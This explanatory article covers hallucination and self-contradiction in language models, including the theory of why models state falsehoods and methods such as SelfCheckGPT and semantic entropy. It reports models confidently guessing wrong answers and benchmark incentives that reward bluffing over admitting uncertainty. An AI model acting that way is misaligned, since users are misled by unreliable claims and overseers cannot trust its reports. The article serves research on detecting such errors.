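# Self-contradiction and factual error in language models: detecting them by consistency checks, and training on the result

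## What self-contradiction and factual error are, and why language models produce them

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text in response to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain false statements, which are called factual errors or, more popularly, hallucinations. Models also contradict themselves by making two statements about the same thing that cannot both be true, sometimes within one answer and sometimes in two answers to the same question.

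Self-contradiction and factual error are related because a model that has not learned a fact tends to give different answers when asked about it repeatedly. Disagreement between its answers therefore suggests an error, and one can detect it without looking anything up. Researchers have used this to build error detectors, and then to train models by rewarding answers that agree with the model's other answers. This training uses agreement as a proxy for truth, but a model can also give the same false answer every time. Whether the proxy is good enough depends on how often that happens.

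Chatbots can give different answers to the same question in ordinary use. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to five leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five marking criteria was consistency, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially the same answer over time and under different wordings.

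Full Fact found that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases it found clear failures of consistency, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer at all. Chatbots also made errors that they could repeat every day for ten weeks without contradicting themselves, such as presenting outdated figures as current or giving the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

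Some factual errors change each time a model is asked the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for lead author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why one question gets several answers

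A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample, and asking the same question again can produce a different one.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the software picks the likeliest token more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking that token approaches one.

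At temperature zero, a model returns practically the same answer on every attempt, whether it gave that answer a probability of 95% or 3%. Agreement among such samples is therefore worthless as evidence that the answer is correct. A check that compares answers has to sample at a temperature high enough for the model's uncertainty to produce different answers.

Besides random sampling, web search can also change an answer, because many chatbots use it and the results vary from day to day. In a trial earlier in 2026, Full Fact kept a separate list of the chatbot mistakes it found before publishing its own articles on the claims, when those articles could not yet have influenced the answers.

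### Contradiction, error and unfaithfulness

Comparing long answers requires splitting them into claims, which are single checkable statements. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: her place of birth, her year of birth and the number of prizes she won.

A language model contradicts itself within one text when, for example, its biography of Marie Curie gives her birth year as 1867 and later says she turned thirty in 1890. It contradicts itself between samples when it answers the same question with 1867 one time and 1871 the next. Both kinds of contradiction can be detected from the model's output alone. A factual error is a claim that doesn't match the world, so "born in 1871" is an error even if the model never writes anything else.

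Unfaithfulness to a supplied document is different from both self-contradiction and factual error. If a model summarises a news article and adds a detail that the article lacks, the summary is unfaithful even if the detail is true. A faithful summary of an inaccurate article can repeat the article's factual errors. Checking for unfaithfulness means comparing an answer with the document, which is a separate task from comparing a model's answers with each other.

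People can easily tell whether two claims contradict each other, but checking many pairs by hand is tedious, so researchers often use an entailment model. It takes two sentences and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. For example, "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" implies "Curie was born in the nineteenth century", contradicts "Curie was born in Paris", and is neutral to "Curie studied physics".

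### What disagreement proves, and what agreement does not

If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. All consistency checking relies on this principle, which holds for any subject and any model. It does not imply that the other statement is true, since both can be false.

Suppose a question has one right answer, and a model is sampled ten times. Six samples give the year 1912, three give 1913 and one gives 1921. At most one of these answers is right, so at least four samples are wrong, and all ten may be. In general, if the most common answer appears in $m$ of $n$ samples, at least $n - m$ samples are wrong. When all the samples agree, this minimum is zero, but they could still all be wrong.

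Any given answer therefore falls into one of four cells. The bottom-right example is the birthday case above; the other three are illustrations.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The samples agree** | Asked for the chemical symbol for gold, a model answers "Au" every time. | Asked what Vikings wore in battle, a model answers "horned helmets" every time. This is a self-consistent error. |
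| **The samples disagree** | Asked for the year of an obscure treaty, a model gives the right year in six samples out of ten, and this answer is one of the six. | Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gives three different wrong dates. Each is an inconsistent error. |

A consistency check can only tell whether a model's answers agree with each other (the rows of the table), but users want to know whether the answers are true (the columns). The check is useful to the extent that true answers are mostly consistent and false ones mostly inconsistent. Logic does not guarantee this pattern, which depends on the model and the questions.

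Two answers can look contradictory when they are not. A question may be ambiguous. Someone who asks about a rule in "the UK" may get the English rule in one sample and the Scottish rule in another, and each can be correct for its place. A question may have several right answers, as when someone asks for the name of a physicist. Facts change with time, so the correct name for an office-holder may differ between March and April. Answers can also differ in precision without conflicting, as "1867" and "the 1860s" do. A check that ignores these cases will report errors that the model has not made.

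Precision and recall are standard measures of how well a detector works. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, and a detector flags 40 answers, of which 24 are wrong. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Setting the detector to flag more answers usually raises recall but lowers precision.

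AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No threshold lets an agreement check flag self-consistent errors without flagging every other answer too, because an answer that all the samples share already has the best possible score.

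### Why models state falsehoods

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and behave well. Both stages contribute errors, which do not all show the same pattern under repeated sampling.

The pretraining objective rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that actually comes next. When the model cannot predict which continuation that will be, it scores best by spreading probability over the plausible ones. After "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is far more likely than any other kind of text, so the model learns to produce a date even if it has not learned the correct one.

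Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. They show that a model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument uses the set $V$ of valid statements and the set $E$ of plausible errors.

1. Use the model as a judge. Show it a mixture, half of it drawn from the valid training text and half of it errors picked evenly at random from $E$. Count a statement as "valid" if the model's probability of generating it is above $1/|E|$, and as "error" otherwise.
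2. Suppose the judge accepts an error. By the rule in step 1, the model then has a probability above $1/|E|$ of generating that very error.
3. Suppose instead that the judge rejects a valid statement. The model has then given low probability to something that does occur in the text. A model whose output matches the text in its overall share of low-probability statements must put that share somewhere, and since there are far fewer valid statements than errors, most of it lands on errors.
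4. Add the two together. The model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the judge's rate of misclassification, less two corrections:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small for facts like birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, at the single threshold $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues show that standard pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

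So generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, and where there is no pattern to learn, a model has no way to recognise them. A person's name, for example, doesn't reveal their birthday. For such arbitrary facts, the paper gives a more concrete bound, extending Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound builds on Alan Turing's idea that in any large sample, the share of things seen only once is a good estimate of how much has not been seen.

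The "about" stands for correction terms, one of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. This term is nearly 12 percentage points with a million examples, enough to cancel much of the bound, but only half a point with a billion.

Errors of this sort tend to vary from sample to sample because of calibration. When a fully calibrated model gives answers with 90% probability, nine in ten of them are right, so it cannot routinely put 90% of its probability on a wrong date. When it does not know the dates, it has to spread its probability over several possibilities. Consistency checking works best in this case, because how often an answer recurs among the samples is a fair estimate of the chance that it is true.

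That best case assumes that the training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* set up a framework that later theorists have adopted, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents. It counts as a "fact" anything the source of the training text could have contained. If the text is false, a model that matches it is well calibrated to the text but wrong about the world.

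Training text contains falsehoods, some of them very common. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and give it no formal treatment, since copying an error needs little explaining. It is the most damaging cause of error for consistency checks, because a myth repeated on thousands of web pages gets a high probability and the model states it in nearly every sample. Post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but a developer has to know about a misconception to train against it.

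Some errors occur because a model is bad at a task. "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but when asked to count the Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. This is probably partly because models receive text as tokens, in chunks such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. This case doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, because the samples disagree, so a consistency check would flag the error, but a majority vote would still give a wrong answer.

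One mistake can also lead to others, because each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own errors. If the first sentence of a biography wrongly has its subject studying in Paris, the next sentences are likely to add a Paris professor and a Paris thesis. Kalai and colleagues list this effect, known as snowballing, among the causes of error that earlier researchers identified. Snowballing makes false answers more coherent, so a search for contradictions within the text may find none. A fresh sample can start with a different city, in which case comparing the samples reveals the error, but this fails if the model makes the same first mistake every time.

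### Why post-training leaves models guessing

Developers can change a model after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Declining to answer in this way is called abstention. Developers have good reason to want fewer falsehoods, so it is puzzling that they have not trained models to abstain more.

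Developers can use preference training or reinforcement learning to favour an honest "I don't know", if the preferences or scores reward it. In preference training, a developer gives the model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

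*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing because the field's most popular tests reward it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, as in a school exam without negative marking. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still place an abstention below a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, and developers compete on these rankings.

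As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points at $t = 0.9$. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. They want this scoring in the mainstream tests because a separate hallucination test can easily be outweighed by the widely followed leaderboards.

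Right-or-wrong grading also affects consistency, because the guess with the highest expected score is the single most probable answer. A model that gives 3% probability to one date and 2% to each of several others does best by naming the 3% date every time. Enough training for such tests would turn inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones without adding to the model's knowledge. How far this goes in real models is an empirical question, but some loss of calibration does occur. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and reinforcement learning weakened the match.

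### How often current models are wrong

Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading because the term has no fixed meaning and the figures can change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model. Early copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from later the same day gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

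*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. It reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, not how often it answers wrongly across all questions.

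Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, since it gave a wrong answer to about 22 of every 32 questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

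Results were much worse a year earlier. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, reported a highest accuracy of 39%, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Only three leading models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The newer edition drops questions that had become too easy, so a direct comparison understates the progress since then. However, knowledge and restraint have not improved together. The model with the most correct answers in late 2026 still guesses on most of the questions it cannot get right. Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score also don't separate guesses that would change on a second attempt from those the model would repeat.

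## Finding two statements that contradict each other

One can test whether a model would repeat a claim by having it state the same fact again and comparing the two statements. Mündler, He and colleagues at ETH Zurich automated this in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023). Their procedure requires only prompting the model, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret, and it doesn't look anything up.

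### Asking for the same fact twice

The procedure goes through a text that a model has written, one sentence at a time:

1. Extract a triple from the sentence, consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Hide the object, and have the model write a new sentence that fills the gap.
2. Give both sentences to a second model. Have it reason in writing about whether they conflict, then answer yes or no.
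3. If the answer is yes, delete the conflicting detail from the original sentence. Then repeat the check.

In one of the paper's examples, a model's description of the computer vision researcher William T. Freeman said he was born in 1955. When the year was hidden in the triple (William T. Freeman, was born in, 1955), the model filled in 1960. The two sentences contradict each other, and both are false, since Freeman was born in 1957. Choosing either year would have left an error in the text, so the procedure deletes the year instead.

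The prompt in step 1 can constrain the new sentence too little or too much. A model prompted only to continue the description will probably write about Freeman's university or research, which can't contradict a sentence about a birth year. A model given the original sentence to paraphrase will copy the year. Mündler and colleagues found that prompts that were too loose or too tight produced fewer usable pairs. Hiding only the object keeps both sentences about the same fact and leaves the model free to answer differently.

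They tested the procedure on 360 descriptions written by four models and had human annotators judge the sentence pairs. Depending on the model, between 15.7% and 22.9% of sentences contradicted their second version, with ChatGPT at 17.7%.

With ChatGPT as the judge, the detector reached an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. The revision step removed 76.3% to 89.5% of the contradictions.

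In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false. This is good evidence for deleting the conflicting detail rather than choosing one version of it, although in the remaining cases deletion may remove a true detail. Another 2023 finding was that 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions could not be settled using text on the web, so checking for contradictions can catch errors that a search engine would miss.

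The main practical drawback was that checking and revising a description took 79 to 90 times as many tokens as the description itself, or roughly 40,000 to 45,000 for a 500-token text. Each sentence requires newly generated text, a written argument and a verdict, and sometimes a revision and another check.

Repeating the question only once is also a weak test. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong date with probability $p$. A single fresh answer will differ from it with probability $1-p$, which is 97% if the model's guesses are spread over many dates and $p$ is 3%, but only 40% if $p$ is 60%. Drawing more samples helps when $p$ is 60%, but not with self-consistent errors, which the model repeats in nearly every sample.

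### Contradictions inside one long document

A single long answer can also contradict itself. The obvious check is to compare every sentence with every other. A document with $n$ sentences has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 703 for a 38-sentence document and almost 180,000 for a 600-sentence story.

Checking every pair can also produce false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless pairs, it will raise about seven false alarms in the 38-sentence document, which may contain one real contradiction or none. Pairwise checks also miss contradictions that only appear when three or more statements are read together. For example, a report might say in separate places that a committee has five members, that three of them voted for a plan, and that four voted against it. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true if each member has one vote.

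The alternative is to give a model the whole document and ask whether it contradicts itself. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) built the standard test for this, *CONTRADOC*. They took news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts, had GPT-4 write a statement contradicting something in each, and either inserted the statement or replaced the original with it. Human annotators then confirmed that the result was contradictory. The dataset has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without.

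When asked whether a document contradicted itself, yes or no, GPT-4 was right on 53.8% of the documents, barely better than chance. It was nearly always right when it said yes, but it said yes for only 8% of the contradictory documents. It did much better with more help. When the prompt stated that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, GPT-4 included the planted one 70.2% of the time, compared with 16% for random picks. When Li and colleagues gave it one of the two conflicting sentences, it found the other in 77.2% of cases. So GPT-4 could often recognise a conflict with this help, but it was weak at finding one on its own and at deciding to report it.

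People have the same difficulty. On a subset of 150 documents, human readers correctly flagged and located 26.7% of the planted contradictions, compared with 34.7% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 found contradictions more often when the two statements were far apart, which is the opposite of what one would expect. It found 89% of those more than four sentences apart but only 51% of those within a single sentence. This is probably because the distant contradictions were more often of an easy kind. GPT-4 found 88% of contradictions about numbers and 85% of plain negations, but only half of those about a character's emotions.

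### Why reasoning step by step did not settle it

A natural remedy is to have the model reason in writing before it answers. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tried this with two small open models on ContraDoc in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, then trained the models to do it better. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two rows, added for comparison, are calculated from the make-up of the dataset. "Agreement" is the share of documents on which two runs of the same method give the same yes-or-no verdict. The final column counts a yes as correct only if the model also cites the right evidence.

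| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Agreement | Accuracy with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 52.3% | 27.9% | above 72.3% | 48.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 52.1% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 38.5% |
| Reasoning after training | 62.7% | 64.9% | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Always "yes" | 50.4% | 67.0% | 100% | – |
| Always "no" | 49.6% | 0% | 100% | 49.6% |

Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled F1 but did not improve accuracy. The precision and recall figures imply that the model went from flagging about 16% of documents to about 68%. Because half the documents in the dataset are contradictory, flagging more documents is enough to raise F1, and flagging all of them would raise it further.

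The verdicts also became unstable. Two runs agreed on 58.5% of documents, close to the 57% or so expected if each had answered "yes" at random 68% of the time. High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since a detector that always answers "no" agrees with itself perfectly.

Chen and colleagues traced the instability to incomplete reasoning. The model examined different sentences from run to run, so whether it found the contradiction depended partly on chance. To fix this, they first trained the model on worked examples by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, keeping only those that reached the right verdict. Then they used reinforcement learning with three rewards: one for the correct verdict and evidence, one for the required format, and one for coverage, the share of the document's sentences that the reasoning refers to.

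Coverage rose from 24.5% after the first stage to 84.9% after the second. The model's average output grew from about 470 words to 809.

The contribution of the coverage reward is less clear. In the stricter test that requires evidence, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 44.9% with the worked examples, to 49.6% with the format and accuracy rewards, and to 51.1% with the coverage reward. That last gain is only 1.5 points, and the final accuracy is only slightly better than never flagging anything would achieve. However, these models had seven and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones.

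Larger models now do better than the near-chance results of 2023. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ContraDoc test with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which was right on about 74% of documents but flagged about 30% of those without a contradiction. Those two figures imply that it caught about 78% of the contradictory documents. In a more realistic mix, with a contradiction in only one document in ten, about 22% of the flagged documents would be real cases.

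Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to locate every conflicting sentence, since a bare "yes" leaves the reader to search the document. Their method, redact-and-retry, repeatedly deletes the sentences the model flags and resubmits the document until the model finds nothing more. In a final call, the model reviews all the flagged sentences and keeps those that seem truly inconsistent. This located the conflicting sentences better than asking once, taking a vote over several answers, or having the model criticise its own answer. It didn't improve the yes-or-no verdict, because the first pass determines it.

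### Entailment models and language-model judges

Another approach is to send a judge only the most promising pairs of sentences instead of the whole document. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) did this for synthetic legal documents about an invented aerospace company, which contained planted contradictions. For each sentence, the system keeps at most the five others closest to it in meaning, so a 38-sentence document yields no more than 190 pairs instead of 703. This is sensible because contradictory sentences are nearly always about the same thing, but it can't help with a conflict spread over three sentences.

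A small, fast entailment model then classifies each remaining pair. Its recall was 81.6%, but its precision was only 37.3%, so almost two in three flagged pairs were not contradictions. GPT-4o, prompted to decide whether both statements could be true at once, had a precision of 74.4% and a recall of 76.3%. The F1 scores were about 51% for the entailment model and 75% for GPT-4o.

Combining the entailment model with GPT-4o gave an F1 of 89.5%, far above either model alone, so the two evidently make different mistakes. GPT-4o receives only the pairs that the entailment model has labelled contradictory or is unsure about, which saves calls to the more expensive model. If the two then disagree, a weighted score favours the more confident one.

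People struggled here too, and human evaluators reading whole documents noticed a planted contradiction in only 43% of cases. Annotators who received the candidate pairs agreed with each other 96% of the time on contradictions within a document. The difference is a good reason to put two short statements side by side, as the ETH procedure does.

### False alarms

Contradictions are harder to detect in real documents than in synthetic ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) used a Gemini and a GPT model to look for contradictions in privacy policies. With a prompt that did not define "contradiction", precision was 17.1% for Gemini and 9.1% for GPT. Adding a precise definition raised it to 25.0% and 26.3%, which still left about three in four flagged contradictions false.

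Many false alarms are pairs of statements about different things. In one pair flagged in that study, one statement listed WhatsApp Ireland as the service provider for users in the EU, and the other listed WhatsApp LLC in the United States as the contact for privacy enquiries. The statements are compatible because the two companies have different roles.

Some statements seem to contradict each other but refer to different times. An example in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) pairs a statement that China had already lent Ukraine $10 billion with one that China had not yet granted any new loans. Both can be true, since the first is about past loans and the second is about new ones.

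*Time as Structure* (2026) describes a system for reasoning about time in legal documents. The paper acknowledges that when documents are independent, the line between a contradiction and two provisions that lawfully apply in parallel is ill-defined. The system also needed a rule against comparing a date with a duration, because "the lease ends on 31 December" and "the lease runs for twelve months" can express the same fact.

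A strict definition can screen out many of these cases. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their answers, requires the judge to point to two specific passages that cannot both be true. They must concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure. The answer must not have withdrawn either passage or offered it merely as an alternative. This last condition matters for models that reason in writing, because an answer that gives one value and then corrects it has not contradicted itself.

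Making the judge stricter doesn't help with contradictions that never reach it. The detector in *Time as Structure* found all five conflicts in the documents used to develop it, but only one of the four planted in test documents. All three misses happened during extraction, before the comparison; in one case, the system had never extracted the event in question. Models can miss even obvious cases at this stage. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* reports a model that failed to pair two identical clauses when asked to find matching statements. The ETH procedure has the same weakness, because it never generates a second version of a claim that its triple extraction leaves out.

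### How often newer models contradict themselves

The most detailed recent counts of contradictions come from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models with 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker running on OpenAI's o4-mini extracted passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs, and had to quote both sides of every contradiction it reported. The checker also counted lapses such as anachronisms and shifts of style, so the totals cover somewhat more than strict contradictions.

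GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and the older GPT-4o had 0.711. The most common errors concerned the timeline and details such as names, quantities and a character's appearance. In two Qwen models, the erroneous passages had higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning the models spread probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. This fits the idea that models contradict themselves where their predictions are less certain.

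These rates are much lower than the 15.7% to 22.9% of sentences in the 2023 study, but progress explains only part of the difference. A model writing a story can see its earlier text and stay consistent by copying from it. In the ETH procedure, the model fills a gap without seeing its first answer. A model can therefore be very consistent within one text and still give a different birth year when asked again.

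The counts for very long stories are probably too low. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) found that a judge given a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words lists far fewer contradictions than expected for that length. For one writing system, the measured error rate fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again between 50,000 and 100,000, although the writing had not improved. The paper therefore has the judge look for errors only in about the last 10,000 words, but check that passage against everything before it, so that the number of errors to list stays manageable at any length.

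Tests also miss contradictions when they stop too early. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) ran story simulations for 20 steps. Stopping after 10 would have missed 36.9% of the contradictions in a group of Qwen models and 56.1% in a group of frontier models. Contradictions about time were the most common in both groups.

The highest recent contradiction rates outside fiction also come from questions about the order of events. *Time as Structure* asked two models pairs of such questions about legal documents. Giving the same answer to both questions in a pair is a contradiction, whichever event came first. One model contradicted itself on 61 of 190 pairs (32%) and the other on 99 of 189 (52%). A system that worked out a single timeline and answered both questions from it never contradicted itself, but it answered only 41 pairs with one model and 54 with the other.

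## Scoring agreement across many samples of the same answer

The ETH procedure asks a model for each fact one more time and checks whether the two versions conflict. Asking ten or twenty more times gives a count of conflicts instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A developer can then rank answers from most to least suspect and choose a cutoff afterwards. Any such number is an agreement score, although for most of the scores described here, a high value means the samples disagree.

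### Comparing each sentence with fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, scored whole passages of text this way. They had GPT-3, then one of the leading models, write a short biography at temperature zero. They drew 20 more biographies from the same prompt at temperature 1 and compared each sentence of the original with all 20. They tried five ways of comparing:

- Similarity. A standard measure called BERTScore finds the sentence in each fresh biography that most resembles the original one. The score is one minus the average resemblance.
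- Questions. One program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and another answers them from each biography. The score rises with the share of answers that differ from the original.
- Rare words. A count of all the words in the 21 biographies gives each word a probability, and the least likely word in the sentence sets its score.
- Entailment. An entailment model compares the sentence with a fresh biography and produces a value $z_e$ for "implies" and $z_c$ for "contradicts". The probability of contradiction is $e^{z_c}/(e^{z_e}+e^{z_c})$, and the score is its average over the 20 biographies.
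- Prompting. A language model answers yes or no to whether a fresh biography supports the sentence. If it answers no for 14 of the 20, the sentence scores 0.7.

Human annotators labelled 1,908 sentences from 238 biographies and found errors in 73% of the sentences. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores the share of sentences that are of the kind being detected, which is 73% for false sentences. The last column gives the correlation between the method's average score for a biography and the annotators' average score.

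| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Similarity | 82.0% | 44.2% | 0.58 |
| Questions | 84.3% | 48.1% | 0.61 |
| Rare words | 85.6% | 58.5% | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5% | 66.1% | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 93.4% | 67.1% | 0.78 |
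| Prompting, with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6% | 73.1% | 0.86 |

Entailment and prompting both beat GPT-3's token probabilities, even though they use only text. Prompting was slightly better than entailment but needs 20 calls per sentence, or about 160 for a typical eight-sentence biography. Manakul and colleagues therefore considered entailment more practical.

Using a reference text instead of the samples (bottom row) barely improved the detection of false sentences, but most sentences were false. A harder task was to find wholly invented sentences in biographies that were not entirely invented. On that task, prompting reached 53.2% with GPT-3's own samples and 65.3% with the Wikipedia paragraph, against 29.7% for guessing. So the samples were a good substitute for a reference when nearly everything was wrong, but a noticeably weaker one when a biography mixed truth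 with invention.

One weakness of the prompting method is that it treats omissions like contradictions. The method checks whether a fresh biography supports a detail, and the answer is no if the biography leaves the detail out. A true detail that GPT-3 mentions only occasionally will therefore look suspect.

### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence against other samples. Semantic entropy instead measures how widely all the samples spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined it in the journal *Nature*. The calculation has four steps:

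1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Take them one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing group. If the two answers imply each other, the new one joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Estimate the probability $p_i$ of each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

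Entropy is a measure from information theory of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entailment model in step 2 must receive the question with each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and so can't imply anything.

The grouping in step 2 keeps differences in wording from raising the entropy. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two that mean the same gives 0.33, which better reflects that the model names the right city 90% of the time.

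There are two versions of step 3. The simpler one only counts, so a group with seven of ten samples gets a probability of 0.7. It works with any chatbot. The other version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s)}{\sum_{s} P(s)}$$

$C_i$ is the group and $s$ runs over the sampled answers. $P(s)$ is the answer's probability, averaged over its tokens on a logarithmic scale so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Suppose four differently worded answers have $P(s)$ of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two mean the same. The three groups get probabilities of about 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.73. Counting the answers in each group instead would give probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an entropy of 1.04. The two versions found errors about equally well in the *Nature* study, so a developer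 without access to token probabilities can use counts and detect errors nearly as well.

For ten samples grouped 7, 2 and 1, counting gives

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats.}$$

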